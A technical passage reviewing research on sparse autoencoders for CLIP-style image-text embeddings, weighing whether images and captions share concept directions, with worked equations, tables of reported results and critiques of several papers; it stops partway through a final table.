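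Even if the model were exact, the data wouldn't determine the concepts. Earlier work on independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent causes from their mixtures, proved that infinitely many sets of causes can explain the same data when the mixing is non-linear. The linear sums in an SAE have a similar ambiguity. Suppose that image embeddings represent "dog" with the vector s + a and text embeddings with s + b, where s, a and b are at right angles. A dictionary can reproduce both embeddings exactly with two one-modality features, along s + a and s + b, or with one shared feature along s and one-modality remainders along a and b. As with the group-sparse theorem, a tight limit on active latents favours the first, split dictionary, which needs only one active latent per embedding, unless a and b are small enough to ignore.

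To choose between such dictionaries, Dhimoïla and colleagues introduce the Iso-Energy Assumption. They define a latent's energy as its average squared activation, and assume that a truly shared concept has the same energy in both modalities:

$$E_{\text{img}}[z_k^2]=E_{\text{txt}}[z_k^2]$$

A latent for s can satisfy this equation, but a latent for s + a that only images activate can't. The equation compares averages over whole collections, so checking it doesn't require matched pairs.

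Equal energy is an imperfect sign of shared meaning. Many photographs show the sky but few captions mention it, so a good sky feature would have more energy for images. The latent that Liao and colleagues found for pugs in images and "umpire" in text could have equal energy in both. Dhimoïla and colleagues apply the assumption loosely, counting a feature as shared if images account for between 5% and 95% of its energy. The sky feature could therefore have almost 19 times as much energy for images as for text and still count as shared.

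### A reward for matching codes

Dhimoïla and colleagues build the assumption into a matching pursuit SAE, which picks its latents one at a time. For a batch of b matched pairs with image codes z and text codes w, the training loss of their aligned SAE is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{SAE}}-\frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\frac{z\cdot w}{\|z\|\,\|w\|}$$

The added term is β times the average cosine similarity of matched codes, with a minus sign because training minimises the loss. Identical codes for every pair would give the best possible score and satisfy the assumption, because every latent would then have equal energy in both modalities. But the loss is stricter than the assumption because it compares individual pairs, not just averages.

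The group-sparse loss of Kaushik and colleagues penalises using separate latents, whereas the aligned loss rewards the product of the two weights on the same latent. In the earlier example of two codes with single weights of 3 and 4, sharing a latent lowers the group-sparse loss from 7 to 5 and the aligned term (without β) from 0 to −1. Dividing both weights by ten divides the group-sparse loss by ten but leaves the aligned term unchanged, so the aligned loss doesn't push activations towards zero.

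When two codes have no latent in common, the gradient of the aligned term is zero for every active weight, so the loss cannot directly bring the codes together. The group-sparse loss, by contrast, still shrinks unshared weights. The aligned term can only strengthen an overlap that already exists, although updates from other pairs may create one because both modalities use the same dictionary.

Like the group-sparse loss, the aligned loss can be lowered by making a latent active for every input. On CLIP, values of β below 0.0001 had almost no effect, and values above 0.001 consistently produced such latents. Dhimoïla and colleagues chose a value of about 0.0001, under the rule that the penalty may reduce explained variance by at most 0.05.

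Whether this weight is small depends on how the implementation scales the reconstruction error. If it sums the squared error over CLIP's 512 coordinates, making a pair's codes identical lowers the loss only as much as reducing the error by 0.0001. If it averages over the coordinates, the same change is equivalent to a reduction 512 times as large, or about 0.05. That is over a third of the standard SAE's error on CLIP (0.141), so the weight would not be small.

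### The test with known concepts

The aligned SAE, which has an added penalty, recovered synthetic concepts better than a standard SAE did. Each synthetic embedding combines one frequent modality-specific direction with 19 concept directions. Dhimoïla and colleagues made one version of the data in which a concept has nearly the same direction in images and text, and another in which the two directions clearly differ. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity, which nobody knows for real embeddings.

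| Concept directions in the two modalities | SAE | Matching accuracy | Dictionary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Standard | 0.29 | 0.396 |
| Identical | Aligned | 0.52 | 0.184 |
| Different | Standard | 0.83 | 0.197 |
| Different | Aligned | 0.81 | 0.185 |

Matching accuracy is the average cosine similarity between the activation patterns of paired learned and true latents. Dictionary distance measures how far the learned directions would have to move to match the true ones.

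When the directions were identical, the standard SAE learned one-modality features that weren't in the data, which is the clearest evidence that ordinary training can miss shared features. When the directions differed, the two SAEs did about equally well, so the aligned loss doesn't seem to produce false shared features. This second result is relevant to the later objection by Lee, Kwon and colleagues that forcing a shared code degrades reconstruction when the directions differ.

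The aligned SAE's score of 0.52 is still well below the 0.8 that both SAEs reach on the other data. Its directions are equally accurate on both kinds of data, so most of the remaining error must come from which latents it activates for each input. The test also treats all concepts in a dataset alike, but CLIP might use the same direction for some concepts and different ones for others. It is unclear how the aligned loss would handle that mixture.

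### Shared features in six models

For the main study, Dhimoïla and colleagues trained standard and aligned matching pursuit SAEs on a million LAION embeddings from each of six models: two sizes each of CLIP and OpenCLIP, plus SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Each code had 20 active latents. The aligned SAE explained slightly less variance than the standard one on CLIP ViT-B/32 (0.837 versus 0.859) and nearly the same amount on the other models.

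The large majority of features in the aligned dictionary were shared, and each had moderate energy. A small number of one-modality features had very high energy. The high-energy text features were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. No two were ever active together, and 46 per cent of all inputs activated one of them. Half the inputs were texts, so about 92 per cent of texts activated exactly one. These features therefore seem to be variations on the average text embedding. The GSAE's separate pre-encoding biases for images and text could serve the same purpose without using any latents.

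To find out which features account for the alignment, Dhimoïla and colleagues used the BridgeScore, which splits the alignment among pairs of latents. They divided the total score for pairs that include a shared feature by the total score for pairs of one-modality features. The table converts these ratios into the share of the alignment that involves a shared feature.

| Model | Standard SAE | Aligned SAE |
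|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 25% | 81% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 61% | 80% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 80% | 94% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 90% | 94% |
| SigLIP | 58% | 69% |
| SigLIP 2 | 42% | 60% |

Shared features account for most of the alignment in every aligned SAE, but the abstract overstates this by crediting them with the "entire" signal. In SigLIP 2, two fifths of the alignment comes from pairs of one-modality features. The ratio rises by more than an order of magnitude only in the smaller CLIP model, although the paper reports a rise of that size across models. In the others it rises by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9.

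Part of this rise is expected from training, because the loss rewards products of matched weights on the same latent, and those products also make up each latent's bridge to itself. A link between a shared feature and an image-only one also counts entirely towards the shared side. A more independent check, which the aligned loss doesn't optimise directly, tests whether one-modality directions separate images from texts while shared directions do not. The score on this check improved on all six models, from 0.847 to 0.915 on the smaller CLIP model but only from 0.897 to 0.899 on SigLIP.

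The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. On the smaller CLIP model, a Top-K SAE with no aligned loss already gets 66 per cent of its alignment from pairs that include a shared feature, compared with 25 per cent for standard matching pursuit. In a larger dictionary with 50 active latents per input, an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and the aligned SAE both reach 73 per cent. So some of the improvement corrects a weakness of matching pursuit. This weakness is surprising, because Costa and colleagues had found that matching pursuit learned more shared features than other SAEs did. But the two results don't strictly conflict, because a dictionary can contain many shared features that contribute little to alignment.

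### Removing the one-modality features

If one-modality features carry only the gap, deleting them should bring image and text embeddings together without hurting retrieval. Dhimoïla and colleagues encoded the LAION embeddings with the aligned SAE, set every one-modality latent to zero and decoded the rest. As a simpler alternative, they subtracted each modality's average from its reconstructed embeddings.

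| Model | Distance between averages, before → after removal | Recall@1, before → after removal | Recall@1 after subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.72 → 0.04 | 0.882 → 0.760 | 0.898 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.71 → 0.05 | 0.909 → 0.891 | 0.917 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.52 → 0.06 | 0.952 → 0.933 | 0.951 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.63 → 0.07 | 0.964 → 0.964 | 0.966 |
| SigLIP | 0.97 → 0.03 | 0.907 → 0.901 | 0.921 |
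| SigLIP 2 | 1.08 → 0.05 | 0.307 → 0.313 | 0.330 |

In five of the six models, recall changes by two percentage points or less. In the smaller CLIP model it falls by 12 points, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that removing one-modality features doesn't harm performance. The standard SAE loses 22 points on that model, so its one-modality features contribute more to the match, but the ordinary Top-K SAE loses only 5 points.

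Subtracting the averages brings them even closer together, to about 0.01, and preserves recall better in every model, but it mixes the two clouds much less. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this by measuring the distance from each image and each caption to its tenth-nearest image, then checking how accurately a cut-off on that distance separates captions from images. On the smaller CLIP model, accuracy was 100 per cent for the original embeddings, 99 per cent after subtracting the averages and 63 per cent after removing the one-modality features. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The one-modality features therefore account for much more than a constant offset, though not quite for the whole gap. Removing them also lowers recall the most in this model.

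All these figures compare reconstructions with other reconstructions, not with the original embeddings, a limitation that Dhimoïla and colleagues acknowledge. The smaller CLIP model classifies 60 per cent of ImageNet correctly with its original embeddings, 35 per cent with the SAE's reconstructions and 34 per cent after the one-modality features are removed. Removing those features lowers accuracy by only about one point, but reconstruction had already lowered it by 25.

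There is a geometric reason why removal might leave retrieval intact. Write an image embedding as $x=\gamma_x+\omega_x$ and a text embedding as $y=\gamma_y+\omega_y$, where γ is the shared part and ω the modality-specific part. If the shared parts are at right angles to the modality-specific parts, then

$$x\cdot y=\gamma_x\cdot\gamma_y+\omega_x\cdot\omega_y$$

If image-specific directions are also at right angles to text-specific ones, the last term is zero, and removing ω from both embeddings leaves every dot product unchanged. Cosine similarities can still change, because removing ω shortens some caption embeddings more than others. Suppose an image has dot products of 0.30 and 0.28 with two captions whose shared parts have lengths 0.6 and 0.5. Rescaling the captions to length one changes these values to 0.50 and 0.56, so the second caption now ranks above the first. The large loss of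 recall in the smaller CLIP model shows that an effect like this, or a departure from right angles, matters in practice.

### Whether removal closes the gap by construction

The difference between the average reconstructed image and the average reconstructed text is

$$\sum_i\big(E_{\text{img}}[z_i]-E_{\text{txt}}[z_i]\big)\,w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of latent i. A latent contributes to this sum only if its average activation differs between the modalities. One-modality features are, by definition, the ones that differ most in relative terms, and here they include the latents with the highest energy. Deleting them is therefore almost bound to shrink the distance between the averages. In a fully split dictionary, deleting every one-modality feature would leave nothing at all, so the gap would be exactly zero and retrieval would be no better than guessing.

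The small distances after removal are thus weak evidence for this view. The mostly preserved retrieval performance and the mixing of the clouds are more informative, because neither follows from how Dhimoïla and colleagues chose the features. They also tested their selection on other data. Removing features selected on LAION reduced the distance on COCO from 0.81 to 0.15 for the smaller CLIP model. Subtracting the LAION averages instead reduced it only to 0.35, so the selected features capture something more general than the averages of one collection. However, removing them also lowered Recall@1 on COCO from 0.534 to 0.430, so they held some information that helps match these photographs with their captions.

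A useful control would be to delete other sets of features with the same total energy. If that hurt retrieval far more than deleting one-modality features does, it would strengthen the case that one-modality features in particular are dispensable. It still would not show whether they carry real information about their own modality. Among the image-only features that Dhimoïla and colleagues show, one responds to badly cropped pictures, which captions rarely mention, but others respond to sports and famous people, which captions can describe. The text-only examples are similarly mixed. They include name-dropping and news, but also ink cartridges and birthdays, which images can show.

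### Editing an image with words

Dhimoïla and colleagues use text to change the image embedding of a ruby into that of a sapphire. They decode only the text's shared features and add the result to the image embedding. Adding the whole text embedding would be simpler, but it would also add everything specific to text, so the result would resemble neither a normal image embedding nor a normal text embedding.

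They tested this on FashionIQ, where each query pairs a photograph of a garment with a phrase describing how the wanted garment differs. They first checked whether the edited embeddings look like image embeddings, again using the distance to the tenth-nearest image. With ordinary addition, a cut-off on this distance separated the edited embeddings from real image embeddings with 86 to 99 per cent accuracy across the six models. With only shared features, accuracy fell to between 61 and 77 per cent.

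An edit can easily pass this part of the test by changing the embedding less. An unedited photograph already has a normal image embedding, and dropping features from the text makes the edit smaller. This reduced edit still improves retrieval. On the smaller CLIP model, the average of recall@10 and recall@50 was 0.567 with the photograph alone, 0.681 with ordinary addition and 0.683 with shared features only. Across the six models, restricting the edit to shared features improved retrieval by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points over ordinary addition.

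The dropped text features therefore contributed almost nothing to finding the right garment, as the account predicts. But the gain in retrieval is small, and much of the improvement in how normal the edited embeddings look could come from removing the average text offset. Subtracting that average from the text embedding before adding it would test this.

### The disagreement over bridges

Papadimitriou and colleagues concluded that CLIP aligns images and text through bridges between separate image and text features. Dhimoïla and colleagues explicitly disagree and attribute the alignment to shared features. But both papers, which Thomas Fel co-authored, report one-modality features with very high energy. The SAE projection effect that Papadimitriou and colleagues proposed also fits the idea that standard SAEs split content that the model itself shares across modalities.

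The results for ordinary SAEs partly support Papadimitriou and colleagues. With BatchTopK, the type they used, about half of the alignment on the smaller CLIP model comes from pairs of one-modality features. With standard matching pursuit, the share is three quarters. Each group seems to describe its own dictionaries correctly. They disagree about which dictionary better describes CLIP, and explained variance can't decide between them because it is nearly the same with and without the aligned loss.

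The strongest argument for shared features is simplicity. If one direction can replace two with almost no increase in reconstruction error, there is little reason to assume two. But on the smaller CLIP model the aligned SAE's squared error is about 16 per cent higher, and we would also expect a small loss of accuracy if the two modalities used slightly different directions that a single latent had to average.

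Dhimoïla and colleagues introduced the equal-energy assumption partly because dictionaries vary with the random seed, and they expected it to lead to more stable solutions. But on the smaller CLIP model, the average distance between dictionaries from different seeds rose from 0.15 to 0.22 when the aligned loss was added, and from 0.26 to 0.32 for the larger dictionary. They rightly caution that a stable dictionary isn't necessarily a true one. Still, if equal energy were enough to single out CLIP's real concepts, adding the aligned loss should have made separate runs agree more.

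## The view that images and text use different directions for the same concept

The group-sparse loss and the aligned loss both push a photograph and its caption towards the same latents, and in a single SAE each latent has only one direction. Lee, Kwon, Min and Sohn, in a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that CLIP doesn't fit this design because it represents "baseball" along one direction in image embeddings and another in text embeddings. If they are right, an SAE with two latents for baseball describes the model correctly.

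### One code and two sets of directions

In their model, a matched pair has a single code z, but each modality has its own directions:

$$x=\sum_i z_i\,\phi_i,\qquad y=\sum_i z_i\,\psi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the direction of concept i in image embeddings and $\psi_i$ is its direction in text embeddings, both of length one. The strengths $z_i$ are the same for the photograph and the caption, and nearly all are zero. The LRH therefore still holds within each modality. Lee, Kwon and colleagues drop only the requirement that $\phi_i=\psi_i$, and call any difference between the two directions cross-modal feature heterogeneity. Even directions one degree apart meet this definition, so the size of the difference matters more than whether there is one.

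The same vectors also fit the account of Dhimoïla and colleagues. With φ = s + a and ψ = s + b, as in the earlier example of "dog", φ and ψ can be described as two directions for one concept, or s can be described as a shared feature with a one-modality companion on each side, a and b. The cosine between φ and ψ is the squared length of s, so a cosine of 0.58 means that the modalities share 58 per cent of each direction's squared length. The accounts predict different things about a and b. If a few high-energy features carry most modality-specific content, a should be much the same for baseball, dogs and umbrellas, whereas it can vary from concept to concept if the modalities represent each concept differently.

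### Measuring the distance between directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues trained one SAE on COCO image embeddings and another on the caption embeddings, each with 8,192 latents and K = 8. They used the first SAE's dictionary directions as estimates of the φ and the second's as estimates of the ψ. The training doesn't match image latents to text latents, so they computed the correlation between every image latent's activations on the photographs and every text latent's activations on the matching captions. Latents that are active for the same pairs probably stand for the same concept. For each of up to 67 million combinations, they then measured the cosine distance between the two latents' directions, which is one minus the cosine, so it is 0 for identical directions and 1 for directions at right angles.

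In CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP (Meta's version of CLIP), image and text latents with a higher correlation tended to have closer directions, but the distances centred on a clearly positive value even for correlations above 0.8. In CLIP, for example, an image latent and a text latent for baseball have a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42. A pair that responds to police officers has a distance of 0.50. The larger versions of the four models showed the same pattern.

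A cosine distance of 0.42 is a cosine similarity of 0.58, or an angle of about 55 degrees. Random directions in 512 dimensions have cosine similarities centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.044, so the two baseball directions are closely related but far from identical. Sonthalia and colleagues found that CLIP's direction for "three" varies even between kinds of images, so it would be surprising if the directions for images and sentences matched exactly.

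Lee, Kwon and colleagues studied only models like CLIP. They left language models that accept images, such as the one Liao and colleagues examined, for future work.

### Other reasons for the distance

The two baseball latents may not represent exactly the same concept. A correlation of 0.67 means that a linear fit to one latent's activations explains 45 per cent of the variance in the other's. With K = 8, an image latent for baseball also has to cover much of what usually surrounds the game, such as grass, uniforms and a crowd, because few other latents can be active at the same time. Captions seldom mention the grass, so the text latent need not cover it. The two directions would then differ because the latents cover different content, even if CLIP used the same direction for baseball in images and text, and likewise for grass. A high correlation is also weak evidence that two rare latents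 represent the same concept. If each is active only once, for the same image-caption pair, their correlation is 1 whatever they represent.

Random variation between training runs also adds to the distance. In the retraining test by Papadimitriou and colleagues, the average distance between matched directions was 0.84 over the whole dictionary but only 0.08 for the most used latents. *Position* (2025) reports a feature consistency of about 0.80 for Top-K SAEs on language-model activations, which corresponds to a distance of 0.20. The baseball distance of 0.42 is therefore too large to be retraining noise if the latents are heavily used, but unremarkable if they are rarely used. Lee, Kwon and colleagues don't report a direct control, which would be to train two SAEs on the same image embeddings with different seeds, match their latents by correlation, and measure the distances in the same way.

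The modality gap could also have separated the directions. The paper doesn't mention subtracting each modality's average embedding before training. The SAEs have bias terms, but the paper doesn't specify whether these include a bias that the decoder adds back, which could absorb the average. The training protocol comes from Papadimitriou and colleagues, whose equations have no such bias. Without one, the image and text directions for the same concept would contain offsets that point opposite ways.

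A rough calculation suggests that this effect is too small to explain the result. With CLIP's gap of 0.82 on COCO, each modality's average is 0.41 from their midpoint. If the eight active latents have equal weights, share this offset equally, and are otherwise at right angles, the offset makes up about 2.5 per cent of each direction's squared length, which produces a distance of only 0.05. A distance of 0.42 would require 21 per cent. An SAE needn't spread the offset evenly, but if a few high-energy latents carry most of it, as in the dictionaries of Papadimitriou and colleagues, the baseball latents contain even less. Repeating the measurement on centred embeddings would settle the matter with little effort.

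### How different directions would split a dictionary

Lee, Kwon and colleagues use their model to explain the modality split. They analyse an encoder that keeps only the largest latent, in the limit where two concepts are almost never active together. With n concepts there are up to 2n directions, one per concept and modality. An SAE with at least 2n latents can give each direction its own latent and reconstruct every embedding almost exactly. No single direction matches both φ and ψ, so a latent shared between them reconstructs embeddings less accurately, and minimising reconstruction error therefore favours the split.

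If the SAE has fewer than 2n latents, some directions have to share. The best shared direction for a group is the top eigenvector of the sum of the matrices $\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ and $\psi_i\psi_i^\top$ of its members, each weighted by the concept's average squared strength when active. For two equally strong directions with cosine ρ, this is the direction halfway between them. Merging them then leaves a total squared error of

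$$2-(1+\rho)=1-\rho$$

The formula depends on the angle between two directions, not on their meaning. Suppose that an SAE has three latents for four directions: photographs of baseball, photographs of cricket, captions about baseball and captions about cricket. The two kinds of photographs have a cosine of 0.8, a photograph and a caption of the same sport have a cosine of 0.58, and all other pairs have lower cosines. Merging the photographs of the two sports adds 0.2 to the loss, while merging photographs of baseball with captions about baseball adds 0.42. The SAE would therefore learn one latent for photographs of either sport and a separate latent for each kind of caption. A smaller dictionary can merge the image and text versions of a concept if they are close, but it may merge different concepts first.

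Lee, Kwon and colleagues tested this on synthetic embeddings with 1,024 shared concepts, 512 image-only concepts and 512 text-only ones. They varied the distance between each shared concept's image and text directions, and compared one SAE for both modalities with two half-size SAEs, one for each modality. When the directions were close but not identical, the single SAE often merged them and recovered them less accurately than the two SAEs did. When the directions were identical, the single SAE did better.

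The single SAE merged directions in this experiment even though it had 8,192 latents and the data contain at most 3,072 distinct directions (two for each shared concept and one for each of the others). Dead latents may have reduced the number it could use, as Lee, Kwon and colleagues suggest for SAEs in general. Either way, training didn't reach the fully separated solution that their proof identifies as best, so the proof is an imperfect guide to what a trained SAE will do.

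A split can also occur when the directions are identical, as in the synthetic test by Dhimoïla and colleagues. Each of their embeddings included a frequent modality-specific direction, which the data of Lee, Kwon and colleagues lack. A split therefore doesn't show that the directions differ, although different directions are one possible cause.

### Matching latents after training

If the directions do differ, an SAE can't represent a concept exactly with one latent for both modalities. Lee, Kwon and colleagues therefore train without any pressure to share and look for corresponding latents afterwards:

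1. Train one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, using only the reconstruction error.
2. Encode the matched training pairs and compute the matrix C of correlations between image latents and text latents, leaving out dead ones.
3. Find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation, using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems.
4. Renumber the text latents so that each has the same number as its image partner.

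In symbols, step 3 finds the permutation matrix

$$\hat P=\arg\max_P\ \text{tr}(CP)$$

where the trace adds up the correlations of the matched latents. Renumbering changes no direction and no activation, so the reconstructions stay exactly as they were. The photograph and caption codes can now have active latents in common, and encoding a new caption doesn't require its photograph.

A small example shows how the matching works. Suppose that three image latents and three text latents have these correlations:

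| Image latent | Text: "dog" | Text: "puppy" | Text: exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Huskies | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Blurred photos | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Picking the highest correlation first would match dogs with "dog". That would leave huskies with "puppy", at 0.10, and blurred photos with the exclamation marks, for a total correlation of 0.83. The Hungarian algorithm instead matches dogs with "puppy" and huskies with "dog", which gives 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.03 = 1.13, the highest total of the six possible matchings. In the renumbered text code, "puppy" becomes latent 1, "dog" becomes latent 2 and the exclamation marks stay latent 3.

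The example also shows two weaknesses. Because each latent may have only one partner, the matching with the highest total correlation can split up the best individual pair. This limit also prevents the matching from representing the links that Papadimitriou and colleagues found between one image feature and a cluster of text features. The algorithm also pairs two unrelated features, blurred photos and exclamation marks. The published procedure excludes dead latents but sets no minimum correlation, so real one-modality features get partners too. Lee, Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that inferring correspondence from joint activation may be less accurate when images and captions match poorly.

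### Steering and monosemanticity

Lee, Kwon and colleagues tested the matched latents by using text to choose how to edit image embeddings. They trained the SAEs on CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings of CC3M with K = 32, and used COCO's 80 object categories as target concepts. For each category, they found the text latent whose average activation rises most when a caption mentions the object. They added the direction of its matched image latent to the embeddings of 100 photographs without the object, then retrieved the test images closest to the edited embeddings. Their method retrieved images of the target object more reliably than SAEs trained with the group-sparse loss or the aligned loss, as measured by mean average precision and mean reciprocal rank.

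This shows that the matching often links a text latent to an image latent for the same object. It is weaker evidence that the two directions differ in a way that matters, because the edit searches among images using a direction learned only from images, while the other methods use directions that also have to reconstruct text. A more specific test would repeat the search with the text latent's direction instead of the matched image latent's. If CLIP has a separate image direction for each object, the image direction should do clearly better, even after centring.

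The scores also measure only whether the retrieved images contain the object, not whether they still resemble the original photograph. If the added direction and the photograph's embedding are orthogonal unit vectors, the edited embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. A method could therefore score well by retrieving typical pictures of the object that don't match the rest of the scene.

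They measured monosemanticity with the score by Pach and colleagues, using MetaCLIP as the separate encoder. Their SAEs kept high scores over more latents than the alternatives did, for both images and text. They computed the score within each modality, so it shows that the latents are coherent but not that matched latents mean the same thing. In the example above, the husky latent and the "dog" latent could both score perfectly. Applying the two-modality score of Kaushik and colleagues to the matched latents would test whether their meanings correspond.

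### From the modality gap to different directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues also prove that any model with a modality gap has at least one concept with different directions in the two modalities. If every concept had the same direction in both, x and y would be the same weighted sum of the same vectors, so x = y and their cosine would be 1. So if the average cosine of matched pairs is below 1, at least one $\phi_i$ must differ from $\psi_i$.

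The proof is valid within the model, but the model assumes that a photograph and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. This assumption fails on COCO, which has several captions for each photograph. If each caption had the photograph's code z, they would all have the same embedding $\sum_i z_i\psi_i$, but CLIP generally gives different sentences different embeddings.

The conclusion no longer follows if a caption can omit something in the image. The earlier photograph of a dog in the snow at dusk has the embedding (0.8, 0.48, 0.36) along dog, snow and darkness. A caption that mentions only the dog and the snow has the embedding (0.8, 0.48, 0), rescaled to length one. The cosine similarity between the two embeddings is 0.93, even though images and text share the same direction for each concept.

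The proof would hold if we treated darkness as a concept whose text direction is zero, as Lee, Kwon and colleagues do for the image-only concepts in their synthetic data. But then every feature found in only one modality counts as a concept with different image and text directions, and we can't use the proof to distinguish their view from the view that images carry information that text lacks.

A constant offset has a similar effect. In the simple picture of the gap, with s + g for the image and s − g for its caption,

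$$\cos(x,y)=\|s\|^2-\|g\|^2=1-2\|g\|^2$$

With the CLIP gap of 0.82, g has length 0.41 and the average cosine is only 0.66, even though every concept in s has the same direction in both modalities. The model can represent the offset only as an extra "concept" that is active for every input and points in opposite directions for images and text. This extra concept satisfies the conclusion that at least one concept differs between modalities, but it does not show whether the direction for baseball differs. It also violates the assumption that concepts are rarely active.

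*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation that removes the causes earlier work had proposed for the gap between image and text embeddings, such as different random starting points for the two encoders. The gap remained at the end of training, and the paper attributes it to contrastive training itself. This suggests that a gap can arise even if the two modalities represent concepts in the same way.

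The proof also uses an unusual definition of the gap, under which a gap exists unless every image has the same embedding as its caption. The usual measure is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, which can be zero even if no matched pair coincides. *Cross the Gap* (2025) reports that fine-tuning CLIP with a temperature of 1 reduced this distance to 0.007, whereas a temperature of 0.01 left it at 0.88. Comparing the image and text directions for baseball in these two models would help test whether the offset between the averages causes the directions to differ. If the distance between the directions stayed near 0.42 in the model with almost no offset, the offset couldn't be its cause.

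### Whether the difference is systematic

Doubts about the proof don't affect the measured distances, and there are good reasons to expect CLIP's directions to differ. Lee, Kwon and colleagues suggest that training aligns some concepts more than others. When at most one concept is active at a time, the average similarity of matched pairs is proportional to

$$\sum_i \phi_i\cdot\psi_i\;E[z_i^2\mid z_i\neq0]$$

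so aligning the two directions of a strong concept raises it more than aligning those of a weak one. They infer that frequent concepts may end up better aligned than rare ones. They report distances by correlation and not by frequency, which leaves this prediction untested.

Contrastive training may also favour different directions for a concept, because a caption has to distinguish its photograph from others but doesn't have to resemble it. Suppose that the image directions for baseball and grass have a cosine of 0.6. If the caption direction for baseball were the same as the image direction, baseball captions would also have high similarity to photographs of lawns. Removing the caption direction's component along the grass direction prevents this, and the result has a cosine of 0.8 with the image direction for baseball. Park and colleagues described the same difference in language models,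 between the direction for reading a concept and the direction for changing it. If this explanation is right, the different directions are part of how CLIP matches images with text.

The differences between image and text directions could still follow one rule for all concepts. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) rebuild image embeddings from the text embeddings of concept names, much as SpLiCE does. They argue that the two modalities have different geometries, so they first multiply all the concept embeddings by one learned orthogonal matrix. This can rotate or reflect the embeddings but leaves the cosines between them unchanged. With CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet accuracy is 48.0 per cent for their reconstructions, 42.9 per cent for SpLiCE's and 61.9 per cent for the original embeddings. Their method also uses a different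 vocabulary and loss from SpLiCE, so the comparison doesn't show how much the matrix contributes.

Image and text directions for the same concept may also be related by a difference in scale. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) corrects the gap by matching each coordinate's standard deviation as well as its average, because shifting alone can leave images and text with different ranges. If CLIP stretches some coordinates more for images than for text, an otherwise shared direction will differ between the modalities even after centring.

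One could test whether such a rule exists by fitting an orthogonal matrix to half of the matched direction pairs and applying it to the other half. The held-out half is essential because an orthogonal matrix in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters and could fit many accidental matches. If the distances between the held-out pairs fell to the level of retraining noise, images and text would have the same arrangement of concepts in different orientations, and one correction would let them share a dictionary. If the distances stayed near 0.4, each concept would need its own pair of directions.

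## Whether forcing a shared code costs reconstruction

If images and text use the same direction for a concept, an SAE can represent a photograph and its caption with the same latent without raising the reconstruction error. If the directions differ, a single latent can't match both, and the error should rise. If the modalities share a direction but each adds its own information, the error should stay low as long as some latents remain free to represent that information. The error under forced sharing can therefore help distinguish these three cases, but only if the penalty that forces the sharing doesn't raise the error in some other way.

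### The two propositions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues calculate the cost for the smallest possible case. There is one concept, with direction φ in images and ψ in text, and the cosine ρ between them is above 0 and below 1. The SAE uses the same weights for encoding and decoding and keeps only its largest latent. Proposition 1 concerns the group-sparse loss and gives two critical values of its weight λ:

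$$\lambda^{*}=\frac{1-\rho}{2-\sqrt{1+\rho}}\cdot\frac{E[z^2]}{E[z]},\qquad \lambda^{**}=\sqrt{1+\rho}\cdot\frac{E[z^2]}{E[z]}$$

Below λ\*, the best SAE has separate latents for φ and ψ and makes no error. Between λ\* and λ\*\*, it has one latent, whose direction is halfway between φ and ψ, and the squared error per embedding is (1 − ρ)/2 times E[z²], where z is the strength of the concept. Above λ\*\*, the best SAE activates no latents.

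When ρ = 0.6 and the strength is a constant 1, the total loss is 2λ with separate latents, 0.4 + 1.26λ with the merged latent, and 2 with both latents inactive. Merging gives the lowest loss when λ is between about 0.54 and 1.26, with an error of 0.2 per embedding. Above that range, the loss is lowest with both latents inactive.

The switch from one solution to the next is abrupt, and the proof explains why. Suppose one direction w of length one represents both embeddings, and let r be the length of the vector (w·φ, w·ψ). The total loss is

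$$2-r^2+\lambda r$$

This curve is concave, so its lowest point is always at one end of the possible range, either r = 0, where the latent is inactive, or r = √(1 + ρ), the halfway direction.

Proposition 2 does the same for the aligned loss of Dhimoïla and colleagues, which rewards the dot product of the two codes instead of their cosine similarity. This loss has only one threshold, 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is 0.5 for ρ = 0.6. Above it, the two directions merge with the same error of 0.2. The latents never go silent, because silent latents give a loss of 2 and separate latents give a loss of 0.

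In a CLIP code with 32 equal weights, each weight is about 0.18. The threshold λ\* for the two baseball directions, whose cosine is 0.58, is then 0.10, twice the λ of 0.05 that Kaushik and colleagues chose for CLIP. At λ = 0.05, only concepts with a strength below about 0.09 would merge, and those below 0.04 would become inactive.

The cosine version of the aligned loss has a threshold of (1 − ρ)E[z²], or 0.4 in the example. Dhimoïla and colleagues use a weight of about 0.0001, which is 4,000 times smaller, or about eight times smaller if their code averages the error over CLIP's 512 coordinates. If the one-concept result carries over to real codes, neither method should merge most pairs of directions that are 55 degrees apart. This fits the earlier synthetic test, in which the aligned SAE recovered clearly different directions about as well as a standard SAE.

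### A second active latent

Both propositions allow each embedding only one active latent, and their results depend heavily on this restriction. The following calculation, which is not from any of the papers, reuses the pair x = (1, 0) and y = (0.6, 0.8) from the example for the group-sparse theorem but allows two active latents per embedding. One option is the theorem's construction, which shares the direction of x. Another is to share the direction halfway between x and y and give each modality its own latent for the remainder.

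| Dictionary | Total squared error | Group-sparse loss | Dot product of the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for x and y | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Direction of x, and the remainder of y | 0 | 1.97 | 0.6 |
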